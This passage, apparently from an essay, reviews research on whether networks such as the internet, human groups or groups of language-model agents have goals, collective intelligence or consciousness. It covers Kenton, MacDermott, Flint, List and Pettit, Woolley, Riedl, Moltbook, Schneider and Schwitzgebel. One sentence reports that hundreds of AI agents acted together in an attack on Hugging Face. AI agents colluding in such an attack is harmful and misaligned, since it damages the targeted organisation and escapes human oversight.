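and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The cheese is still usually on the right, but going left is now the better way to reach it. A mouse that wants the cheese should switch once it has had enough trials to learn about the change. If the experimenter changed the ice for a single trial without its knowledge, even a very clever mouse would make the wrong choice.

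The same method can separate ends from means. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice once the experimenter gives it cheese wherever it ends up, then it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Clayton and Dickinson's experiment with the scrub jays was similar, since the birds changed where they searched after learning what they would find there.

The thermostat that an electrician has wired to the air conditioning fails this test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known how it would be connected, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say much the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning, which try actions and receive rewards for good results. The training process adapts to what the actions achieve, but the finished program generally doesn't, because its rules no longer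 change.

This seems the best of the tests to me, because it excludes the rock without requiring a list of every possible goal. But the experimenter still has to choose which variables to include, and that choice can change how many agents the test finds. For example, one common kind of learning program has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how good they are. The test finds two agents in a detailed model of this program and one in a coarser model, and Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. Their procedure also wrongly treats a person and a robot that share a goal as a single agent.

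### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Instead of a yes or no answer, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calculate a score. They compare the system with an imaginary agent that has a certain goal and is more or less good at pursuing it. The probability that this agent chooses an action is proportional to

e^(β × expected utility of the action)

where β is how strongly it favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score is how much better the best-fitting version of this agent predicts the system's choices than random guessing does:

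score = average of ln P(action), for the best β, minus ln(1 / number of options)

Suppose a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, so the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A stone also scores 0, because it has only one option.

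The score depends on how hard the goal is to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a grid with a cliff along one edge, the score of the best strategy fell. Reaching a large area is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, since many other strategies would get there too.

A thermostat does very well on this measure. If it can turn the heating on or off and always turns it on in a cold room, it gets the full 0.69 for making cold rooms warmer. The miswired thermostat always makes cold rooms colder, and it still gets 0.69, because a system that reliably avoids a goal scores as highly as one that reliably reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases. That would at least show that something had gone wrong, but the test by Kenton and colleagues identifies the fault, which is that the thermostat didn't adapt.

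The choice of variables matters here too. Any system with fixed responses gets the maximum score for the goal of doing whatever it does, so it would be pointless to measure how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes. Computing the score also requires trying other behaviours in the same environment, which would be difficult with a worldwide network.

### Returning to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition doesn't require us to identify any decisions. A person building a house fits it, because they will carry on after a storm knocks down a wall.

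A marble in a bowl also passes the test, since it rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it. Daisyworld returns to a mild temperature after many changes in sunlight, although no daisy is trying to regulate the temperature. An incompetent agent, however, may fail the test. A beginner at chess wants to win but will lose from most positions against a good player. Returning to a target is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having it as a goal, though checking for this behavior is a reasonable way to find systems worth examining.

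Kenton and colleagues point out that Flint's definition leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint also suggests checking whether we can redirect the system to a different target. We can redirect a thermostat by turning its dial, but to change where the marble comes to rest, we would have to reshape or tilt the bowl. But this test would make the thermostat look like an agent again.

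### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such measures show only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

In the first example, a mouse may be looking for cheese in a maze that has none. No strategy will get it any cheese, so all strategies are equally good, and we can't tell a determined search from random wandering. In the second example, the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse that wants to reach the black hole would behave just like one that has no interest in it.

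In both cases, the score defined by MacDermott and colleagues is 0, provided the model only includes whether the mouse gets the cheese or ends up in the hole. The mouse's choices make no difference to the outcome, so the imaginary agent chooses at random for every value of β and predicts the mouse's choices no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in the maze without cheese, so every behaviour there is equally goal-directed. That is true, but it is a reason to use a better test, such as putting cheese in the maze and seeing whether the mouse goes for it, rather than to conclude that there is nothing to measure. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a system may be goal-directed even if there is no evidence that it is.

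Rajcic and Søgaard's other objections are harder to answer. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, it may want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Feeding the mouse first or offering it something else can rule out some of these possibilities, but others will always remain. Real agents also respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

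The best reply is that a measurement can depend on a choice without being arbitrary. A train's speed is 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track and zero relative to a seated passenger, but everyone who measures it against the same thing should get the same answer. Similarly, once we specify a maze and a piece of cheese, there is a fact about how well the goal of reaching the cheese predicts a mouse's movements. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that "is it goal-directed?" may have no single answer until we specify the goal, the options and the surroundings. They also accept that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, so the practical disagreement is smaller than their title suggests.

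### Trying the measures on language models

Language models are a harder case than mice in a grid, and some researchers have worked on measuring their goals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, began with artificial worlds with ten states and four actions. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to distinguish strategies that were optimal for some reward from random ones. The strategies it rated as more goal-directed stayed in the same place less often and kept more options open.

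They then tried a similar method on LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 2023 language model. They trained some copies on maths problems with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others with feedback on only one random token per text. They reasoned that a system has to look further ahead when rewards are rare. A classifier using the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds of copies apart, even when they had been trained on a different set of maths problems. It placed copies with feedback on ten tokens between the two.

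This shows that the type of training leaves a recognisable trace, but not that the trace is a goal, because Xu and Rivera had no independent evidence that the copies with rare feedback were more goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical of looking inside models. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers did no better than chance at telling from a network's weights which task it had learned. But Xu and Rivera used activity, not weights, so this result is only weak evidence against their method.

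Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a behavioural test that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025. It measures how well a model can do each part of a task, then calculates how well the model would do the whole task if it fully used those abilities. Suppose a model's skills should let it build the tallest possible tower of blocks in 80 out of 100 attempts, but it does so in only 60. The gap suggests that the model could have done better, which the success rate alone wouldn't show. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed in this sense, though those models are now well over a year old. The test also only measures how fully a model pursues a goal that someone has given it, so it can't show whether the model has goals of its own.

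Language models may meet Kenton and colleagues' criterion more easily than the programs their paper discusses. A language model's weights usually don't change after training, but the model can read that circumstances have changed. If we tell it that the button that used to open a door now locks it, the model may well choose a different button without any retraining. That would be some evidence of agency in that task.

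### Who adapts when a cable breaks?

None of these researchers applied their tests to the internet, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. To apply any of the tests, we have to say what the system is, what goes in and out of it, and what it might be trying to do.

| What is inside the boundary | Inputs | Outputs | Possible goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers and their software | Packets, route announcements, failed lines | The next line for each packet | Deliver packets |
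| Routers and the firms that run them | The same, plus prices, payments and complaints | Routes, repairs, new cables, fees | Keep customers connected and make money |
| All machines and all their users | Sunlight, weather, earthquakes | Everything people do to the rest of the planet | Unclear, perhaps growth or survival |

Suppose an anchor cuts an undersea cable. Routers stop announcing routes that use it, and their neighbours switch to other routes. The routers score well on the measure of goal-directedness. A router that chooses between one working line and one dead one, and picks the working one 99 percent of the time, scores about 0.64 out of a possible 0.69 for the goal of delivering packets. The network also meets Flint's definition if another route exists.

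A comparison like the one with the balloons could give a different result. The device explanation is that each router follows its owner's preferences and otherwise takes the shortest route on offer. The agent explanation is that it tries to deliver packets quickly. Both predict the detour. But the detour may fill up with traffic, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which carries the route announcements, doesn't take congestion into account. A system that was trying to deliver packets quickly would move some of them to a quieter line, whereas routers will typically go on using the crowded one until an engineer intervenes. If the rule gives each actual choice a probability of 0.99 and the goal gives it 0.90, then after 100 choices the odds are 1.1^100, or about 13,800 to 1, in favour of the device. (These probabilities are invented too.)

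To apply Kenton and colleagues' criterion, we need a case in which the same action starts to have a different effect. A broken cable is not such a case, because routers already have rules for dead lines, just as a thermostat has a rule for cold rooms. Pakistan Telecom's false route to YouTube is a better test. Sending packets along the route that looked best no longer got them to YouTube, but routers in much of the world kept doing it. Engineers noticed the problem and corrected the routes.

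TCP had a similar failure on radio links, where packets are often lost to interference rather than congestion. Older versions of TCP slowed down anyway, which didn't help. Engineers had to change the software or make the links more reliable. In both cases, people had to make the changes because the machines, like the miswired thermostat, didn't adapt on their own.

The people who run the networks pass the test easily. In January 2022, a volcanic eruption broke the only cable connecting Tonga to the rest of the world. The operators set up satellite links while they waited for a repair ship, which restored the cable after about five weeks. If another cable had been available, they would presumably have rerouted traffic to it.

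So the routers and their operators together count as an agent, or as several agents, just as a thermostat and its designers do. But this doesn't show that the internet has a goal beyond those of the people who run it. The procedure treats a person and a robot with a shared goal as one agent, and it could make the same mistake with thousands of operators who all want packets to arrive. A network that adapted to achieve something none of its operators, owners or users was pursuing would be better evidence.

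Some software on the internet does more of the adapting itself. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to maximize predicted clicks. If its makers base the predictions on users' past behaviour, a change in how content affects people's opinions will change the predictions, and retraining will change the system's recommendations. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the system is then influencing people in a goal-directed way, even if nobody intended it to. Someone who feels that her news feed wants her attention may therefore be partly right, although the firm chose the target and the system that pursues it is much smaller than the internet.

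The tests are less informative about whether routers have the goal of staying switched on. During the Egyptian shutdown in 2011, the routers could do nothing to stop staff from disconnecting them. Their score for that goal would be 0 whatever they did, just as a mouse would score 0 for reaching cheese in a maze that had none.

Testing all the machines and users together is even harder. An experimenter can change the ice under a mouse or the heater connected to a thermostat, but every experimenter is part of this system, and hardly anything outside it could be made to respond differently to its actions. We could look for natural experiments, such as a solar storm that disabled satellites and power grids around the world. People would certainly adapt, but it would be hard to find anything in the whole system's response that their own goals didn't explain.

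## Can a network of people or AI agents have abilities and aims of its own?

The best evidence that a network could have aims of its own comes from groups small enough to study, such as courts and companies. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents, with views that may differ from their members' views. If they are right, scattered people, each with their own mind, can together form an agent, so the internet's users could in principle form one too.

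### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit start from a problem that legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable if a valid contract existed and the defendant did something it forbade. Three judges answer as follows:

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant do what it forbade? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
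| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three judges accept each ground for liability, but two of the three reject liability itself, so the majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's views are consistent.

The court can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on liability, in which case the defendant wins. It can also vote on the two grounds and let the law determine the verdict, in which case he loses even though most of the judges think he should win. Pettit gives the reverse case in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. An appellant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or someone forced him to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. A majority therefore favours a retrial, even though each ground is rejected by two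 of the three judges.

Better voting rules don't make the problem go away. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) discusses a theorem that List and Pettit had published two years earlier. It says that when questions are logically connected like this, no procedure can meet four conditions at once:

- it works for any consistent views the members might hold
- it gives every member equal weight
- it settles each question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question
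- it always produces a complete and consistent set of answers

A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give up one of the other conditions. For example, it could let one member decide everything, or let its answers to some questions override the majority's view on other questions.

Groups that act over time can't easily ignore this. Suppose a club's three-person committee votes in January to freeze fees, in March to hire a coach, and in June to protect all other spending. Each motion can pass by two votes to one without any member being inconsistent, but the club can't afford all three. If the committee treats its earlier decisions as binding, it must cut other spending in June, even though most members oppose the cut.

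List and Pettit conclude that such a group has a view of its own. The members' votes and the procedure for combining them fully determine that view, so List and Pettit aren't proposing anything like Maeterlinck's spirit of the hive. But we can't always work out the group's answer to a question from the members' answers to that same question.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A spreadsheet that recorded the judges' votes on the two grounds and applied the law would produce the same verdict, and nobody thinks a spreadsheet has a view about the contract. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the argument empirically and makes a related criticism, that the dilemma shows a gap between the rationality we expect of a person and what we expect of majority voting. On this account, the dilemma can help us design institutions, but it doesn't show that groups have minds.

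A better reason to call some groups agents is that they act on their conclusions and change course when the results change. If a company's new product loses money, the company can look into why, settle on an explanation and withdraw the product. It would have kept selling the product if it had made a profit. A company can also pursue a merger that most of its staff oppose. It can do these things because its accounts, managers and board together give it one position to act on. So the intuition is right about some networks of people, which can have aims that most of their members don't share.

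A market's prices are fairly consistent because if gold is cheaper in London than in Zurich, traders will buy it in London and sell it in Zurich until the gap nearly closes. But each trader does this for profit, and the market has no board or procedure that turns the resulting prices into a decision about what the market should do next.

The internet is even less organised. Two websites may contradict each other about whether a vaccine is safe, and the internet as a whole has no procedure for choosing between them. Some groups within it do have procedures. Wikipedia's editors have rules for settling disputes, and the Internet Engineering Task Force adopts technical standards by what it calls rough consensus. These organisations may well be agents, but neither decides for the whole internet.

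### Are some groups more intelligent than others?

A group might also have abilities of its own. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and her colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups of two to five, using two studies with 699 people in total. In the first study, 40 groups of three did five tasks, including brainstorming, visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. One factor, which the researchers called c, explained 43 percent of the variation in the groups' scores.

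*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) describes such findings as the equivalent of general intelligence for groups. But even with five unrelated tasks, the largest factor would explain at least 20 percent, since each task contributes a fifth of the variation. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, the factor's share is

(1 + 4r) / 5

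A share of 43 percent then means r is about 0.29, so groups that did well on one task had a moderate tendency to do well on another.

More surprisingly, c was only weakly correlated with the members' intelligence, at 0.15 for their average and 0.19 for the most intelligent member. Its correlation with social sensitivity, which the researchers measured by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes, was 0.26. Groups also did worse when a few people did most of the talking.

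Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, failed to replicate this. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between groups, and neither equal turn-taking nor the number of women improved group performance. Bates and Gupta did find that groups differ in general ability, so they were mainly disputing the cause. If they are right, c is mostly an indirect measure of the members' own intelligence.

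In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed published data and argued that the factor explained little of the variation in many of the tasks. They also pointed out that a few groups that weren't trying could produce the pattern, because such groups do badly at everything.

The largest analysis so far, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), supports Woolley. It pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, which also predicted how well groups did on further tasks. How members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. The analysis used much more data than either of the critical papers, but Woolley co-wrote it, so an equally large independent study would be valuable.

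For the internet, it matters whether the factor also appears when people don't meet. LSE Business Review's *'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) reports that it may not. However, a 2014 study that Woolley worked on found it in groups that communicated only by text.

Even if the factor is real, it measures how groups perform relative to one another. The best group in a study could still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone. To show that a network has an ability of its own, researchers have to compare the network with its parts.

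### Ten language models and a hidden number

Christoph Riedl, first author on the pooled analysis, later looked for such an effect in groups of AI models. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a guessing game in which ten copies of a language model each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, aiming for a total that matches a hidden target. The models can't communicate and aren't told how many of them there are. After each round they are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

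Suppose the target is 247. If all ten models choose 24, the total is 240, and if they all choose 25, it is 250. Models that think exactly alike will alternate between these totals forever. To win, the models need to take on different roles without discussing them, such as seven choosing 25 and three choosing 24.

Riedl measured this kind of coordination with mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B. If V is the group's error and X₁ to X₁₀ are the individual guesses, adjusted for the target, one of his scores is

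score = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

A simpler example shows what the score detects. Two people each hold up a red or a green card every minute. The colours are random, except that if they match in one minute they differ in the next, and if they differ they then match. Whether the cards match now therefore gives 1 bit of information about whether they will match next. Either card alone gives none, so the score is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. Now suppose both people always show the same colour and switch colours every minute. The shared colour gives 1 bit of information about the next one, but so does each card alone, so the score is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

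A positive score therefore means that the group follows a pattern we couldn't find by watching its members one at a time. Producing such a pattern doesn't take much intelligence, as the cards show. Riedl warns that it is not evidence of sophisticated thought or consciousness.

He ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in each of three conditions. In the first, the models got only the rules and some advice on guessing. In the second, each model also got a persona, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In the third, the models got personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

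Only about 3.5 percent of the groups passed the test individually on the score above, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups. The pooled scores were reliably higher than those Riedl got by shuffling the data. Riedl also tested whether two members' guesses together contained information about their next guesses that neither member's guesses contained alone. This result was significant in 37 percent of groups with only the rules, 44 percent with personas, and 18 percent with the instruction to think about others.

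The instruction had a clearer effect on how well the guesses of three members together predicted the group's next error. They helped to predict it in groups given the instruction, but hardly did in the other two conditions. More of the groups given the instruction also had members with distinct roles. But the guesses of three members predicted the error no better than those of the best two, and Riedl thinks this is because the members were all adjusting to the same feedback.

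These differences didn't clearly help the groups win, since success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions. Groups did better when their members both shared information and held some of it only jointly (p = 0.014), but neither was enough by itself. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses Riedl's study as an example of how to test whether an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. Such a test is better than inferring emergence from an impressive demonstration, but its score measures structure, and a group can have a lot of structure without being good at any task.

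Riedl doesn't claim that the groups outperform a single model, and at this game they probably wouldn't. A single model that chose the total could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. In 7,150 preliminary games with groups of 3 to 15 members, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 percent.

The results also varied with the model. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, won at most 14 percent of their games. Qwen3, a model from Alibaba that reasons at length before answering, got stuck in endless loops of reasoning about what the others might do, until Riedl told it to repeat its last guess whenever it kept reconsidering.

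### What happened on Moltbook

Unlike Riedl's models, internet users have no common task. Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, is closer to the internet in this respect. Only AI agents are supposed to post there. An AI agent in this sense is a language model connected to software that lets it act without step-by-step instructions, whether or not it meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the site's homepage came to list over 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments.

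Within days, posts appeared in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and seemed to be inventing a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Much of this turned out to involve people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects the evidence. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook then claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that a security flaw let humans post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

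Even when an agent did write its own posts, a person had usually told it what to be like. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files specifying an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some leave it a lot of freedom. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an interview study, describes how owners keep their agents' posts novel.

Li also tried to identify human influence from the timing of posts. The software behind most agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. The result is about 0.18 for gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours, and about 1.3 for gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.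 Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this standard, 54.8 percent were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six viral topics and reports that none was clearly autonomous. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Li could classify the timing of only four of those agents. If autonomous agents were just as likely as the others to start a viral topic, the probability that none of the four would be autonomous is

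0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51

So the likelihood ratio in favour of human authorship is at most about 2.

The timing method is also uncertain, because Li had no posts of known authorship to test it against. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Li says in one place that human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that autonomous ones did. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of all posts after the shutdown, which could mean that people had been prompting them, but fads often fade that quickly. An owner could also tell an agent to preach Crustafarianism every four hours, and its timing would look autonomous. The security failures and the owners' files are better evidence of human influence.

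The network might still have been able to do things that no single agent could, regardless of who wrote the posts. In *Superminds Test*, Xirui Li, Ming Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by having disguised agents post problems on Moltbook and waiting for replies.

| Problem | Posts | Posts with no reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct comment on 0.19% of all the questions |
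| School arithmetic with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts correct |
| Continue a sequence of numbers | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments correct |

Two of the models that often power these agents correctly answered 7.0 and 15.7 percent of the exam questions on their own. Of the 35 questions that got comments, the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on 8.6 percent, and at least one comment was correct on 11.4 percent, so the discussions did no better than the individual comments in them.

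This is good evidence that putting millions of capable agents on one site doesn't make the site intelligent. It tells us less about what the agents could do together if they tried, because they had no reason to answer. Li and colleagues didn't post the same problems on a forum for humans, who might not have answered many of a stranger's two thousand exam questions either. The arithmetic results suggest that the agents could combine scattered information on the rare occasions when they took part. In July 2026, according to the evaluation organisation METR, hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

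### The Global Brain Argument

Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, has made a new case for a global brain based on AI systems like these. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, published in the journal *Disputatio*, sets it out in four premises:

1. AI keeps getting smarter until one or more AIs are "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one of these is a global brain system, which has an integrated presence across the internet, adapts as a complex system, and includes or works with leading apps and search engines.
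3. People become nodes in this system, sending it information and receiving information back.
4. If the first three premises are true, these people become part of a global brain.

It follows that these people become part of a global brain. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 is easy to accept, because Schneider defines hyperintelligence broadly. The term covers both superintelligent systems, which outperform people at everything, and "savant systems", which far exceed people in some respects but have serious deficits in others. She counts the chatbots of 2024 as savants, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

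Premise 3 is also true, but its standard is easy to meet. A social media app learns from what its users watch and changes what it shows them, which is enough to make those users nodes. By the same standard, a shopper with a loyalty card is a node in a supermarket's computer system, since the shop records what she buys and sends her matching offers.

Most of the argument therefore depends on premise 2. By Schneider's definition, a global brain must either pursue its own goals or be controlled by an organisation, in which case she calls it "leashed in". If the leashed kind counts, one company's search engine, email, maps and chatbot might together already come close to being a global brain, but its aims would be the company's. This fits List and Pettit's account, because Alphabet's managers can settle a conflict between Google's search engine and its advertising business, whereas no procedure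 reconciles Google's chatbot with a rival's.

An autonomous global brain would be much more interesting, but Schneider offers little evidence that one exists. She says it is hard to tell whether premise 2 is true, and expects it to become true within five to ten years. She finished the paper in January 2025, so her forecast extends to the beginning of 2035.

Few writers on the global brain give a date, but even with one, it would be hard to tell whether this prediction had failed. Schneider suggests that governments may run secret systems, so a global brain could exist without the public knowing. She also thinks that even experts may be unable to tell where such a network begins and ends. She may be right about that, but then the network would be hard to test for goals, because every test of agency requires a boundary around the system.

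Premise 4 is ambiguous. Two things can constantly affect each other without one being part of the other, as a malaria parasite and its host do. Schneider doesn't think that using a laptop makes it part of your mind, though she thinks a well-integrated brain implant could be. She doesn't claim that a global brain would be conscious. So being "part of a global brain" may mean only that someone uses a system that learns from them.

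Schneider's most useful point doesn't depend on any of these premises. Companies test and correct their own AI systems, but nobody is in charge of what happens when the systems of competing companies interact. She compares testing each system separately to studying a single bird to explain a flock. The stock market crash of May 2010 supports her point, though it didn't require a new goal to emerge. Finding such problems in advance would require testing the companies' systems together, since each might behave well alone.

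## Could anyone detect a conscious internet?

Some writers go further than Schneider and argue that the internet may already have experiences. This claim is harder to test than the claim that it has goals, because we can test for goals by observing what a system does, but a system might behave the same way without feeling anything.

### A thousand transistors for every synapse

Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012) reports an estimate by the neuroscientist Christof Koch that the internet has about 10^18 transistors, the same number Kelly later gave for the Technium. Koch multiplied several billion computers by the hundreds of millions of transistors in each. A human brain has about 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another, or about one for every thousand transistors. Koch said that the internet could be conscious "in principle" and that it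 might already feel like something to be the internet, but that this doesn't worry him.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied in Science 2.0's *Consciousness and Internet* that if complexity were enough for consciousness, ecosystems should be conscious too. He also complained that people who say "in principle" rarely name the principle. When an interviewer asked Koch whether a forest could be conscious, he said that it depends on how richly integrated each tree is internally, compared with the interactions between trees (Per Square Mile, *A Neuroscientist’s Radical Theory of How Networks Become Conscious*, 2013). So he doesn't think complexity is enough, which means we can learn very little about whether the internet is conscious by counting its transistors.

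The cerebellum is a better counterexample than a forest, because nobody knows for certain that forests feel nothing. This part of the brain, at the back of the head, has more nerve cells than the cerebral cortex, yet people born without it are conscious. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, attribute this to its wiring, which forms small modules that work largely independently of one another.

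Daniel Dennett told Slate that the internet is the right kind of stuff for a planetary mind, but that its architecture makes consciousness "unlikely in the extreme". Evolution organised the connections in brains for particular purposes, and a network that people built for other purposes would match that organisation only by luck. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel guessed in *When Net Becomes Consciousness* (2009) that humanlike consciousness would not arise spontaneously from the internet, though he thought someone could engineer it. The argument about luck is good if consciousness requires an elaborate design, but not if it requires only some simpler property that many networks have.

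### Is the United States conscious?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a more careful argument, but about a country. Materialists believe we are conscious because of how the matter in us is organised. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that the matter in the United States is organised in the relevant ways too.

Schwitzgebel begins with imaginary aliens. "Supersquids" are as clever as people, and their brains are spread over a thousand tentacles that can detach and swim separately while communicating by light signals. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but have ten million insects inside them where we have nerve cells. They make friends and enjoy Shakespeare, although the individual insects know nothing about him. Schwitzgebel thinks a materialist should accept that both species are conscious. If so, a conscious being can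 have gaps between its parts, and its parts can be animals. Most materialists also think that rabbits are conscious, so they accept that a conscious being needn't be very clever.

He then compares the United States with a brain. A brain has about 10^11 nerve cells with about 10^3 connections each, which makes 10^14 connections. The country has about 3 × 10^8 people, each with about 10^8 light-sensitive cells per eye. If one part in 300 of what those cells respond to counts as information from other people, the total is

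3 × 10^8 × 10^8 / 300 = 10^14

The match depends on the choice of 300, but Schwitzgebel doesn't rely on it. He says an enormous download wouldn't be conscious, because the information also has to serve coordinated, goal-directed behaviour and probably some self-monitoring. He thinks the United States has both. It invades countries and its army goes round mountains, which he counts as goal-directed behaviour, and it monitors itself when its Census Bureau counts the population.

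David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, the objection that the country's abilities may come mostly from its people's abilities and only slightly from the relations between them. The same would be true of an anthead steered by two little people in constant conversation, and we might well deny that it had a mind of its own. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's visual system may also detect a snake largely by itself and then pass on the result. That is true, but a visual system can't do most of what a rabbit does, whereas a single general can plan a campaign. The court with three judges shows that a group's conclusions can depend on its procedure as well as its members, but in that case the judges did nearly all of the thinking.

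François Kammerer argued in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) that materialists can avoid this conclusion by adopting a further principle about groups. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel objects that this principle seems ad hoc, makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and may not exclude existing groups anyway. He is also unsure whether his own argument gives grounds for believing that the country is conscious, challenges materialists to find a criterion that excludes it, or shows that we shouldn't trust universal theories of consciousness.

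Even if the argument works for a country, it doesn't easily extend to the internet. The internet carries far more information than any government, but it has no army, congress or foreign policy. Schwitzgebel remarks that the United States does many things as a unit, while the United States, Germany and South Africa combined do not. Humanity as a whole, which the global brain is supposed to include, may not either, he suggests.

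### Integrated information

Koch's more considered argument comes from *integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004 and Koch helped develop. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another in ways we can't explain by considering each part separately. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi).

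Two lamps can illustrate the idea, with a calculation much like Riedl's score for groups of language models. Suppose each lamp is on or off, all four combinations are equally likely, and every second each lamp copies the other's state from a second earlier. If we know the current state of both lamps, we can predict the next state of both, which is 2 bits of information. But knowing one lamp's state doesn't help us predict that lamp's next state. The whole therefore gives us 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits more than the parts. If each lamp copies its own state instead, the difference is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0, because the lamps are two separate systems.

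This is a simplified version of an early form of the measure. The full calculation also includes the past, and it compares every way of cutting the system and uses the cut that makes the least difference. A cut can block influence in one direction and leave the other open. So if signals only move forwards through a system, with no loops, some cut makes no difference and Φ is zero.

Trying every cut soon becomes impossible. A system of n parts can be split in two in

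2^(n−1) − 1

ways. That is 511 for 10 parts, and about 10^90 for 300 parts, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The internet has billions of computers.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system, and that it isn't well defined for one, a more basic problem that a faster computer wouldn't solve. The formula requires the chances of the next state to depend only on the present state, however we divide the system into parts and time steps. Brains don't meet this condition, and internet traffic measured in packets per second doesn't seem to either, because its bursts come from long transfers.

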